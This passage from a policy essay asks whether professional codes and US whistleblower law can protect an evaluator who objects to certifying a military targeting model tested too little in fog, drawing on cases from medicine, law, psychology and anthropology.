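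Mittelstadt notes that expulsion from ACM or IEEE does not affect a person's ability to work, and this is still true. Uniformed staff face severe penalties, in some cases worse than those a doctor faces, but mainly for disobedience, not for overstating a test result.

Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps beginning with systems built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for police. A targeting model would be an obvious candidate for licensing. But he warned that professional codes can turn attention to unethical individuals and away from the organisations that employ them. If the model caused a driver's death, for example, investigators applying a strict code might focus on why the evaluator signed and pay less attention to why the programme never set a threshold for fog.

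### New codes and registers for AI auditors

The newest proposals concern people who check AI systems from outside the organisations that build or use them. In September 2025 the British technology department published a roadmap for this work, known as third-party AI assurance, which checks whether a system is as trustworthy as its supplier claims. The department planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance professionals need. These could later form the basis for certifying or registering these professionals.

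The plan is for a commercial market, so it would not by itself cover an official or officer who tests AI for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry could ask its suppliers to use certified assessors, which would apply the code to some defence work through contracts. But unless an employer or customer insists on it, a voluntary code fails the test that a norm must apply without consent.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out an audit that state law requires, and the public could report misconduct to the agency. This would be closer to a licence than anything the computing societies offer. But it would cover only audits required by state law, not the Pentagon's own tests. If California tried to register federal staff, it would face the same constitutional obstacle as Maryland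 did.

None of these is a code for AI safety researchers in particular, and neither is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluations.

Private certificates might affect defence staff sooner than any of these schemes. ISC2, an association of security professionals, awards the CISSP, a widely used certificate. Holders must follow a code that puts protecting society ahead of serving an employer, and ISC2 can withdraw the certificate if they breach the code. The Department of Defense accepts the CISSP as a qualification for many cybersecurity jobs, so someone who relied on it for their post might have to requalify or leave if they lost the certificate.

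The department could accept a similar certificate for its AI testers. ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, began offering one in AI auditing in 2025 and requires holders to follow its code. An evaluator who signed the false statement could then lose the qualification their job depended on, and their superior would not control that decision. However, the certificate would not protect an evaluator who refused to sign, and the department could remove it from the approved list at any time.

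## How do other professions bind members who serve the state?

Doctors, lawyers, psychologists and anthropologists have all worked for armed forces, and in each profession some members have objected to what the state wanted. Doctors and nurses have been the most successful at keeping to their codes, and anthropologists the least. The wording of the codes explains only part of this difference. It mattered more whether the armed force needed licensed staff, whether it had accepted the code in its own rules, and who could take a licence away.

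### Doctors and nurses

Military doctors routinely face dual loyalties. The doctor who decides whether a soldier is fit to return to duty is also treating that soldier, while the commander wants the soldier back. The Pentagon briefing *Dual Loyalties of Military Medical Providers* (Military Health System, 2013) gives less routine examples, such as detainees who want to refuse life-saving treatment. It lists professional codes as ethics guidance and adds that military physicians have obligations under their oath of office, the Uniform Code of Military Justice and departmental rules. This list doesn't help a doctor whose code and orders conflict.

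The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' associations, holds that medical ethics are the same in war as in peace. In the United States, licensing gives that position some force. Congress requires military health professionals to hold a current licence before they treat patients independently, and most of these licences come from state boards outside the chain of command. If a board withdraws a doctor's licence, the doctor can no longer treat patients independently in a military hospital.

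In 2012 a British tribunal used this kind of power to strike Derek Keilloh, an army doctor, off the medical register. Soldiers from his battalion had beaten Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel receptionist, to death in Basra in September 2003. Mousa had 93 injuries. Keilloh, who had tried to revive him, later said he had seen only dried blood around the nose, and the tribunal did not believe him.

Keilloh's account resembles the evaluator's false statement because in both cases a professional saw a bad result and left it out. By the time of the tribunal he had left the army and was working as a family doctor, but the tribunal could still end his medical career. The ruling took nine years and came too late to help Mousa, but other army doctors now know that their licence depends on what they report.

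### The nurse who refused to force-feed prisoners

The best-known American refusal took place at Guantanamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba where the military holds terrorism suspects. When prisoners on hunger strike would not take a nutritional drink, staff strapped them into a chair and fed them through a tube in the nose. The World Medical Association considers it unethical to force-feed a competent adult who has refused food, and the American Medical Association also objects.

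In July 2014 a Navy nurse with about 18 years' service refused to force-feed detainees at Guantanamo. Lawfare's *Navy Weighing Fate of Nurse who Refused To Perform Guantanamo Force-Feeding Procedures* describes this as apparently the first such refusal there on grounds of professional responsibility.

After a Navy nurse refused to force-feed detainees at Guantánamo, the Navy first sought to punish him without a trial, according to his lawyer in Military Times' *Navy will not discharge Guantanamo nurse* (2015). He asked for a court-martial instead, and the Navy dropped the charges. It then tried to discharge him, and he won that case too. The Department of Defense next began proceedings to revoke his security clearance, according to the Miami Herald's *Navy reinstates nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantánamo*. Without a clearance, he could not use the department's computers and so could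 not treat patients.

His profession supported him throughout. Physicians for Human Rights, a campaign group, reported that the American Nurses Association gave him an ethics award while the department was considering his clearance. In January 2016 the Navy's surgeon general, a vice admiral, wrote in his defence. The department restored the clearance that April, 21 months after the refusal, and the nurse went back to work, still able to qualify for his pension.

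The nurse won his own case without changing the policy. In May 2016 a lawyer for some of the detainees believed the prison was still force-feeding seven men. No court ruled the order unlawful, so another nurse could not rely on the outcome as a precedent. The military could also spare him, because it had other willing nurses.

An evaluator who refused to sign the weak statement could face the same series of proceedings, ending with one over the clearance. The evaluator would have no surgeon general to write a letter, and there is no association of AI evaluators that could say, with the authority of a whole profession, that the refusal was correct.

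### What the Pentagon put in writing

During the nurse's case, the Defense Health Board, a committee of outside advisers, was finishing a report on medical ethics. The department had asked it how health professionals should balance their duties to patients against their duties as officers, and how free they should be to refuse. The report, *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals* (2015), made 16 recommendations, the third of which was that commanders should excuse health professionals from procedures that violate their professional code. The board did not extend this to military operations, so a doctor who opposed a war would still have to care for the troops fighting it.

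The Defense Health Board also asked for a code of ethics, training, expert advice and a formal instruction. Foreign Policy In Focus' *U.S. Military Medical Ethics Guidelines Limbo* criticised the Defense Department for still not having adopted the recommendations as President Obama's term was ending.

The Department of Defense's *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System*, Instruction 6025.27, took effect in November 2017. It requires the services to tell health staff how to get ethical advice, state dissent or ask to be recused from a procedure they find objectionable. Staff can take a question to trained experts outside their hospital. The services must have policies that support health staff in advising commanders directly on medical ethics, and must teach commanders what health staff may not do. Staff may not take part in torture, and they must report suspected cases.

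Under another paragraph, on conscience, the armed forces will accommodate beliefs "grounded in an applicable professional ethics code" and, as far as practicable, may not use them as a reason to deny someone a promotion or posting. The captain in the evaluator case has no such written recognition. A professional society's code still cannot make an order unlawful, but here the department has told its commanders to take such codes into account.

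The accommodation has wide exceptions. It does not apply if it could harm readiness, unit cohesion, or good order and discipline, and commanders can still punish conduct that military law forbids. The Navy could have argued in 2014, and could still argue today, that the nurse's refusal harmed discipline. But the instruction would have required the Navy to make sure he knew of any existing procedure for requesting recusal.

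The instruction is still in use. The department made only administrative changes to it in May 2025, and the Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Medical Ethics* (2026), issued in June, cites it.

If a similar instruction covered AI testing, the captain could ask to be excused from certifying that the model is fit for use, and could consult an expert outside the colonel's command. The colonel could then ask another officer to certify it. The model might reach the unit just as soon, but that officer would know the captain had asked to be excused.

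### Military lawyers and the dismissals of 2025

Military lawyers, called judge advocates in the United States, also need an outside licence. They belong to a state bar or its equivalent, which can disbar them. The Army's rules of professional conduct, adapted from civilian ones, generally treat the Army, not the individual commander, as the client. They require lawyers to exercise independent judgement and give candid advice, which a commander can reject but should not dictate.

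Congress protected this independence by statute in 2004. In early 2003 the services' top uniformed lawyers had objected in writing to the legal case for harsh interrogation, and the Pentagon adopted that case anyway. The statute, published on GovInfo, forbids any officer or employee of the Department of Defense to interfere with the independent legal advice of the Army's top lawyer or of lower-ranking judge advocates. The other services have similar provisions. AI evaluators have no such law, and one that forbade interference with test findings would help them a good deal.

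The law protects the advice much better than the adviser's job. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), published by Military.com, reports that an acting head already held the Navy's post because the previous head had left in late 2024. Other accounts say Hegseth fired the top lawyers of all three services.

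Hegseth said he did not want them to pose "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". The Associated Press (2025) reported that he also told reporters they were not "well-suited" to advise on lawful orders. He cited no specific advice that had been wrong. ABC 17 News reports that a week before Berger's dismissal, a social media account accused Berger of breaching Hegseth's policy against diversity programmes. The Army denied the accusation.

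Nobody has shown that Hegseth broke the statute by dismissing the lawyers, since he did not tell them what to advise. A defence secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts, and generals have no right to keep their posts for life. The lawyers' replacements and thousands of junior judge advocates could still infer from the dismissals what kind of advice ends a career. The bar had no part in the dismissals because it licenses lawyers and cannot keep them in a particular post.

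According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §7037*, a summary of the Army's statute, the defence secretary must now give Congress an explanation within five days if the Army's top lawyer is leaving before the end of a four-year term. This makes a dismissal politically harder but does not prevent it.

Lawyers further down the chain of command have even less room to act. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent military lawyers in tactical units from acting as a safeguard against misuse of the armed forces. A judge advocate advises a commander but commands nobody outside the legal office. Testers are in much the same position under the Pentagon's role description.

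### Who can discipline a government lawyer?

The bar's main power is to punish lawyers, but it has seldom punished those who work for the government. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers John Yoo and Jay Bybee produced a memorandum that defined torture narrowly enough to allow waterboarding and other brutal methods. The department withdrew the memorandum in 2004. Its ethics office concluded in 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had been reckless, and it wanted to refer both to their state bars.

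David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled the ethics office in January 2010. He thought that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgement, but that the office had not identified a clear enough standard that they had breached. The department did not refer either man to a state bar, and no state bar disciplined them. Yoo went on teaching law at Berkeley, and Bybee was by then a federal appeals judge.

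Both men needed a law licence, and the government did not run the bars. But their employer held much of the evidence and decided whether to refer the case. It is also hard to prove that someone has broken a rule like "give honest legal advice", and the same would be true of the evaluator's "fit for use" rule.

Congress tried to settle the state bars' authority over Justice Department lawyers in 1998 with the McDade Amendment, which makes these lawyers subject to state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers. In March 2026 the department proposed a rule that would let it review any complaint about a lawyer's official work first and ask the state bar to suspend its own investigation (Department of Justice, 2026). If a bar refused, the department would take "appropriate action" against interference. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

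The Justice Department argues that activists are using complaints to punish lawyers for carrying out the president's policies. Any outside code carries this risk, because a disciplinary body can have its own political views. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ moves to block state ethics investigations against its attorneys* (2026) reports that the department told critics it is asking bars to pause investigations rather than end them. But the department also states in its proposal that most bars take no further action after it refers one of its lawyers to them.

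A US Justice Department plan would let the department act first on both employment sanctions against its lawyers and matters involving their state licences. A critic in OPB's *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny* (2026) says the plan would violate the McDade Amendment. NOBC, the national organisation of bar disciplinary lawyers, distinguishes the attorney general's power to sanction lawyers as their employer from the states' power over their licences.

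The department also sued the lawyer-discipline authorities in Washington, D.C., on 13 May, as De Haan (2026) reported in *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*. In August the suit was still pending, and the department called the authorities' work "flagrantly unconstitutional overreach" (Knezevich (2026), in *DOJ Urges Court Not To Dismiss Suit Against DC Bar*).

The case behind the suit concerns Ed Martin, who was interim US attorney for Washington in early 2025. He told Georgetown University's law school that his office would not hire its students until it stopped teaching and promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. The city's disciplinary counsel charged him in March 2026 with violating his oath to support the Constitution, and with improperly contacting judges. Martin tried to move the case to a federal court, but a judge refused on 24 November (Rodgers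 (2026), in *Judge Says Ed Martin Can't Move Ethics Case To Fed. Court*).

According to Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026), the judge, Christopher Cooper, reasoned that the law on moving cases out of state courts does not apply because the disciplinary board is not a court. But Cooper called Martin's worries about local interference "well taken" and said he would urge the board to consider early on whether Martin has immunity, so Martin may yet avoid punishment.

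The draft rule would not cover most military lawyers, because the McDade Amendment covers lawyers from other departments only when they work as special federal prosecutors. The lawsuit could affect them more. If courts accept that disciplining a federal lawyer for official work intrudes on the president's power, judge advocates could make the same argument, and so could an AI evaluator with a state licence.

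### Psychologists and interrogation

Psychologists had licences and a large professional association, but for ten years neither did much to restrain the armed forces. From 2002 psychologists advised interrogators at Guantanamo. In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force to consider whether this was ethical. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. The task force met for a weekend and concluded that psychologists could help with interrogations that were safe, legal, ethical and effective. The APA's board adopted the report within days.

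Since 2002, the association's ethics code had also allowed psychologists to follow the law or a "governing legal authority" if they could not resolve a conflict between that authority and their ethics. Under the code, an order could therefore override a psychologist's ethics. The association did not fully close this gap until 2010, when it ruled out using the clause to justify human rights violations.

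Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, faced stricter rules. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association both told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer to use psychologists. The stricter codes kept some doctors out of the interrogation room, but interrogators could still get advice from psychologists.

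Complaints to licensing authorities also failed. In 2010, New York's licensing authority declined to investigate John Leso, an Army psychologist who had advised on interrogations at Guantanamo, because it did not regard that work as practising psychology. The Texas board cited a lack of evidence when it dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell, who helped design the CIA's interrogation programme. A licensing board for AI evaluators could also reject such complaints if its rules protected paying clients but did not mention the people whom a model might misidentify as soldiers.

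In 2014 the APA hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former prosecutor, to investigate its conduct. His July 2015 report found that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the 2005 guidelines loose, so that they would add no real limits to the military's own rules. The APA officials wanted to please the department, a major employer of psychologists. The APA's ethics director had coordinated the text privately with an Army psychologist. Hoffman also found that the APA had handled complaints in a way that protected prominent military psychologists.

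Several people he criticised dispute his account, and some sued for defamation. They argue that military psychologists had tried to prevent abuse and that the guidelines supported Pentagon rules against it. Even if they are right about their motives, the association did not tell its members how closely it had worked with the department on a policy meant to guide the department's staff.

Other bodies also had difficulty describing the association's position. In February 2015, a member of the public or a board member asked for a change to the passage about that position in the draft medical ethics report. The Defense Health Board's *February 11 2015 Minutes* (2015) record that the board approved the report with the agreed revisions.

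In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. It also barred them from working at sites that violate international law, unless they worked for the detainees or an independent third party, or were treating military personnel. That December General John Kelly, who commanded US forces in the region, responded to this specific rule by withdrawing psychologists from work with detainees at Guantanamo, which general principles had not achieved in ten years.

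But by the time the ban came, the military gave up little by complying. President Obama had outlawed the harshest methods in 2009, and by 2015 Guantanamo's interrogators had little left to ask. Nobody knows whether Kelly would have complied in 2003. The ban also had a drawback for detainees, who could no longer get treatment from military psychologists, although psychiatrists and other staff remained.

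### Anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

The Human Terrain System was a US Army programme that put social scientists in combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2007 they interviewed local people and advised commanders on local society. The programme's supporters hoped commanders who understood a village would use less force there.

The American Anthropological Association's code requires researchers to avoid harming the people they study and to obtain their informed consent. In October 2007 its executive board disapproved of the US Army's Human Terrain System. The board doubted that villagers could freely refuse to talk to someone who arrived with armed soldiers, and feared commanders would use the answers to choose targets. In 2009 a commission of the association found that such work was not a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology.

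The association could not punish anyone, because anthropologists don't need a licence and it had stopped judging complaints against individuals in the 1990s. The Army carried on with the programme and hired mostly people from other fields, such as political scientists, whom the code didn't cover. Three of the programme's social scientists died in the field. The programme had cost more than $700 million by the time it ended in 2014, when the Army was leaving Afghanistan and said the programme was no longer needed.

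The criticism may have had some effect. Well over a thousand scholars are thought to have signed a pledge not to do such work, and the programme would suffer if good anthropologists stayed away. But the Army never had to stop or change the programme to satisfy the association. Someone who objects to testing a targeting model is in a similar position, since the department can give the job to a statistician, a software engineer or a contractor.

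### Four conditions for a code to hold

These cases suggest that a code works in state service through four connected conditions.

1. The employer needs people with a licence. Losing the licence then hurts the employer as well as the professional, and the employer cannot simply hire somebody outside the profession.
2. A body that the employer does not control can withdraw the licence. A commander who orders a breach cannot promise that there will be no penalty.
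3. The code forbids a specific act. The professional can tell the commander exactly what would breach it, and the licensing body can prove that a breach took place.
4. The armed force recognises the code in its own rules. A refusal then has a procedure to follow, and reprisals become harder to justify.

Together, these four features meet the four tests for a binding norm. The specific prohibition makes the duty definite, and the licence applies it to everyone who does the job. The outside body punishes members who breach the duty, and the armed force's own recognition protects those who follow it.

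| Work | Licence the employer needs | Outside body that can withdraw it | Specific prohibition | Recognition in military or government rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes | State boards, British tribunals | Torture, force-feeding | Instruction 6025.27, with wide exceptions |
| Law | Yes | State bars, whose authority the Justice Department disputes | Few that fit disputed legal advice | A statute protects advice but not the adviser's post |
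| Psychology | Yes | State boards, which have been reluctant to act | Interrogation, since 2015 | Covered by the medical instruction |
| Anthropology | No | None | Harm to people studied, work without consent | None |
| AI safety | No | None | False statements, but not weak ones | None for an outside code |

The evidence for this mechanism comes from only a handful of cases, nearly all from the American and British wars after 2001, and publicity may explain some of the results. The Miami Herald followed the nurse's case for nearly two years, and Kelly withdrew the psychologists after a scandal.

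In none of these cases did a profession prevent something that commanders badly wanted. The codes gave individuals grounds to refuse and were sometimes used to punish people afterwards, but force-feeding, harsh interrogation and the Human Terrain System all continued for as long as the government wanted them. If the evaluator's unit badly needs the targeting model, even a licensed profession might only be able to keep its own members' names off the statement.

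### How the state can shape a code

Any profession that wants recognition from an armed force has to negotiate with it, and the armed force may use the negotiations to weaken the profession's code. The APA's task force is the worst example. Rubenstein, in *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment*, says that Defense Department and CIA policies had required health professionals to breach their associations' ethical standards, and wants those associations to make sure that military rules no longer put members in that position. The associations can do this only if they are independent of the department.

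Instruction 6025.27 is a milder case, in which the department wrote its own principles of medical ethics rather than simply adopting the profession's. Under them, the patient is "a primary responsibility", but military necessity may call for "additional considerations". Health staff must pursue their patients' interests while respecting "lawful military authority", a phrase that does not appear in a civilian doctor's code. The department could fairly argue that an army hospital under fire cannot work exactly like a civilian one, and that a code which ignored this would lose the respect of the people it was for.

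There is also a case for having insiders write the rules. Military psychologists knew how interrogations worked, and a task force without any of them might have produced rules that nobody could apply. The 2005 task force was flawed because people with an interest in the result had most of the votes and its members' ties were not properly disclosed. AI evaluation would have the same difficulty, because the people who know how to test a targeting model mostly work for the armed forces or their suppliers, so its code would need some authors who depend on neither.

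### What AI safety work has

AI safety work does not fully meet any of the four conditions. The department can employ an evaluator who belongs to no profession, much as the Army staffed the Human Terrain System with political scientists. Computing societies can only expel their own members, and the department decides which private certificates to accept.

Even a real state licence might not bind federal evaluators without something like the McDade Amendment, because states cannot normally regulate how federal staff do their jobs. The lawyers' recent experience also suggests that the department might challenge a licensing body that tried to discipline someone.

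The specific prohibition would be the easiest to write. A rule against certifying a model for conditions in which nobody has set a threshold would be as clear as the ban on interrogation, and it would cover the weak statement about fog. The colonel could still get around it by setting a threshold low enough for the model to pass, so the rule would also have to specify who may set thresholds.

Written recognition needs only the department's agreement, and Instruction 6025.27 provides a template for recusal, outside advice and direct access to the commander. But the instruction's conscience clause protects health staff whose objections rest on an applicable professional code. If the department copied that clause for AI testing, the captain would still have to find a code that applied to evaluators and gave definite guidance on an untested model in fog.

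## What protects staff who object or disclose?

An evaluator with no professional code to cite can still report that a model performs badly in fog. They can start with their superior and move outwards to a formal dissent procedure, an inspector general, the legislature and the press. American law protects reports at most of these steps, but it was written mainly for people who report wrongdoing, and poor performance in fog may not involve any. The evaluator has fewer options if the information is classified, and the government can punish them by withdrawing their security clearance.

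### Telling the manager

The easiest step for an evaluator is to tell their superior in a memo that the fog trials do not support the words "fit for use". The First Amendment does not protect the memo because writing it is part of the evaluator's job.

In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that public employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the Constitution does not protect them from their employer's discipline for that speech. The Court ruled against Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor who said his office reassigned him and denied him a promotion after he told his supervisors in a memo that a sheriff's deputy had seriously misrepresented the facts to get a search warrant. Under this ruling, an evaluator disciplined for an honest test report written as part of the job would have no First Amendment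 claim, though one disciplined for writing to a newspaper about AI policy in general might.

Congress has partly filled this gap. Since 2012, a civil servant's disclosure can keep its statutory protection even if making it was part of the job. Most employees need only show that the disclosure contributed to a manager's action against them, but those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also prove that the manager acted in reprisal. The Merit Systems Protection Board (2024) applied this stricter requirement to an employee who had made her disclosures in the normal course of her duties. The requirement should not usually apply to AI evaluators, because they look for faults in software rather than misconduct by colleagues.

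The statute for service members also covers reports they make as part of their duties. A company engineer has no First Amendment claim against a private employer and has to rely on the law for defence contractors.

### A procedure for technical dissent

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, lets employees and contractors' staff file a "differing professional opinion" under its Order 442.2. They can do so on a technical question of environment, safety or health once ordinary discussion with management has failed. This procedure suits the fog dispute better than any whistleblower law, and staff can use it without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

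An official first checks that the dispute is technical and not, for example, a complaint about pay. A small panel of qualified people who had no part in the original decision then studies the question. The objector can suggest members. The panel reports to a senior official, who decides in writing, and the objector can appeal to someone more senior. The order forbids retaliation but gives the objector no veto.

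The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, has a similar procedure. In 2013 Michael Peck, its former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but people outside his line of management had examined his argument, and the commission published the file.

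Under a Pentagon version, cleared testers from another programme could decide whether the fog trials support the statement. They might side with the superior. A unit might also receive the model before they finished, so the procedure would need short deadlines. It would still give the evaluator an independent technical answer to a technical objection, which the American military rules do not provide.

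### When an unsafe model breaks no rule

Outside such procedures, protection depends on what the evaluator discloses. The main American statutes protect staff who disclose evidence of a breach of law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". For civil servants, the U.S. Code excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals one of these problems.

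Risk acceptance is a decision of this kind. If the right official has accepted the fog hazard in the required form, a memo that only calls the decision unwise is probably not a protected disclosure. The evaluator would do better to report the trial results and explain whom the model could kill.

The case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, tested the difference between disagreeing with a policy and disclosing a danger. In December 2003 the Washington Post published an interview in which she said her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and she lost her job. According to the Federal Circuit's 2008 decision, the Merit Systems Protection Board treated her remarks as a "policy disagreement over which reasonable minds might differ". The court told the board to reconsider. The law firm Gilbert Employment Law explains that the board had confused the rules for gross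 mismanagement with those for danger to the public, and that someone can disagree with a policy and disclose a danger at the same time. Chambers got her job back in 2011.

In its second decision in her case, in 2010, the court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. As in the hazard matrix, the seriousness is easy to show, but the small number of fog trials leaves the likelihood uncertain. A programme that tests too little therefore makes it harder to prove that its model is dangerous. The evaluator needs only a reasonable belief, but an unknown failure rate is weaker support for it than a known rate of one in ten. As with the engineers' code, the "public" may not include foreign civilians.

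The evaluator might also be protected for reporting that the programme had not done the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires, because a disclosure, unlike a refusal, can concern somebody else's breach. The 2012 reforms also protect civil servants who disclose efforts to distort or suppress technical information, if the suppression would cause one of the listed problems. This could cover a report that a superior had moved the fog results to an annex that the unit will never read.

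### Going to an inspector general

An inspector general investigates fraud, waste and abuse inside a department. All the American evaluators in the case can report to one, and can include classified information if they use secure channels and the office has authority to receive it. But the statutes differ on who else may hear the report and who decides whether the employer retaliated.

| Staff | Main protection | Who else may hear a protected report | Who decides on reprisal |
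|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Almost anyone, if the information is neither classified nor secret by statute | Merit Systems Protection Board, then the courts |
| Service members | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Chain of command, Congress, military investigators | The service's secretary, after an inspector general investigates |
| Defence contractors' staff | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Company managers who handle misconduct, contract officials, Congress | The department, then a federal court |
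| Intelligence staff | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Supervisors, agency heads, congressional intelligence committees | The executive branch |

The captain has weaker protection than the civil servant in one important respect. A captain who suffers a reprisal can ask a military board to correct the record, but generally cannot sue for damages. Retaliation has been a separate offence under military law since 2019, but a commander has to decide whether to prosecute.

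For the company engineer, the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* ties most categories of protected disclosure to a contract, including gross mismanagement of a Department of Defense contract and breaches of law "related to a Department contract". The category that best fits the fog problem, danger to public safety, is not tied to a contract. If the department rejects the complaint or takes more than 210 days, the engineer can sue the employer and ask for a jury. The statute does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, whose contractors come under the intelligence statute.

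The ordinary law leaves out the intelligence agencies, and the U.S. Code lets the president exclude other units whose principal function is foreign intelligence, provided he does so before the disputed personnel action. An evaluator who moved to an excluded unit could lose access to the board even if their work stayed the same.

Official figures on how often complainants win are patchy, and those for intelligence staff show very low success rates. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that an unpublished review by the intelligence community's watchdog had examined 190 reprisal cases at six agencies. The agencies had sided with the employee in one, which took 742 days. Some of the other complaints were surely weak, and the agencies have changed their procedures since, so the figure does not show an employee's chance of success today. For service members, GAO found that the Pentagon's inspector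 general took 526 days on average to finish a reprisal investigation in 2014, against a target of 180. A complainant could be posted elsewhere or leave the military before learning the result.

The watchdogs have also become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Trump also dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against civil servants. For several months of 2025, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals.

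Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised military leaders in September 2025 that a reformed system would mean "no more anonymous complaints". Commanders do sometimes spend months under investigation over groundless accusations. But having to give their name makes complaining much riskier for an evaluator, especially when only two or three people have seen the fog results.

### Congress and the press

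Civil servants and service members have a statutory right to communicate with members of Congress. In October 2025 Hegseth told department staff to go through its legislative affairs office for nearly all contact with Congress. His instruction cannot cancel that right, but a captain might reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

Congress can question generals and withhold money, so a well-informed committee might get more fog trials where the evaluator could not. But staff may disclose classified results only to someone entitled to receive them. Intelligence staff can use a special procedure to bring an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees, but they must take it to an inspector general first, and the definition excludes differences of opinion on public policy. In 2019, a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine reached Congress this way, but only after the acting intelligence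 director had held it back for weeks. Trump later dismissed the inspector general who had judged it credible.

Few of these staff can lawfully go to the press. A civil servant can give a reporter unclassified evidence of a danger, as long as no statute forbids its release. The government dismissed Robert MacLean, an air marshal, for telling a reporter in 2003 that it planned to take marshals off some long flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that his disclosure could be protected, because only a regulation had forbidden it, but by then he had spent nine years fighting for his job. The statutes for service members, contractors and intelligence staff do not list the press as a recipient of protected disclosures.

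Results from a targeting model would probably be classified, and leaking them could mean prison. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst working for a contractor, gave a reporter secret documents on American drone strikes. The documents showed that nearly nine in ten people killed during one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Hale pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. The act does not allow defendants to argue that a disclosure was in the public interest.

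### Losing a clearance

An employer who cannot lawfully dismiss a whistleblower may be able to get the same result by withdrawing their security clearance. The Supreme Court's 1988 *Egan* ruling makes this easier because it prevents the Merit Systems Protection Board from reviewing the merits of a clearance decision. The board may still check whether the job needs a clearance and whether the agency followed its procedures.

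Courts have applied the Egan ruling to people who say they were whistleblowers, although Egan himself was not one. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), an employee claimed that his department had suspended his clearance in retaliation for disclosures. The Federal Circuit held that the board could not consider the claim, because the board would have to judge the department's reasons for the suspension.

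The rule is defensible because judges have little experience of predicting who might betray a secret, and a mistake could be disastrous. But the evaluator's opponents can exploit the rule, since almost any careless handling of a document can support a security concern.

In 2014 Congress prohibited retaliatory security clearance decisions. An employee can ask the agency for a review and then appeal to a panel of three inspectors general, who can recommend a remedy. The employee would be unable to do classified work while waiting, and the final decision would stay within the executive branch. Courts may intervene in extreme cases. In December 2025 a judge provisionally blocked the withdrawal of the clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, because the president had ordered it without the usual individual assessment.

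### Officials who can be dismissed at will

Some senior civil servants lost most of their outside protection in June 2026, when President Trump's order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026) moved posts that influence policy into a category whose holders are career staff but can be dismissed at will. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that the change affected about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 kinds of post, with the most posts in the Department of Defense.

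These officials cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if they are dismissed. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) points out that section 2302, the main whistleblower statute, also expressly excludes posts of this kind. The statute therefore does not protect these officials when they make disclosures or refuse an order that would break a rule.

Agencies must write their own rules against the same reprisals, and can adapt the Office of Personnel Management's *Policy Template*. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that the officials cannot take a claim to the Office of Special Counsel. Wagner (2026) notes that complaints go instead to the employing agency's general counsel, who ordinarily defends the agency.

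The administration defends the change on grounds of accountability. In its final rule, published on GovInfo, the personnel office says that supervisors have great difficulty removing people for misconduct or poor work, and that agencies need to act quickly against staff who deliberately subvert the president's directives. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the office and sits on the Super Intelligence Force, denied that there would be loyalty tests or any interference with whistleblower protections. The largest federal union replied that staff would now be afraid to report waste and abuse. Both claims can be true, because the same conduct is still forbidden but the agency accused of it now decides whether it happened.

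The order also changes the financial consequences of a dispute. An official loses severance pay if the agency states in writing that the reason for removal is misconduct or poor performance. A separate bonus pool rewards outstanding work.

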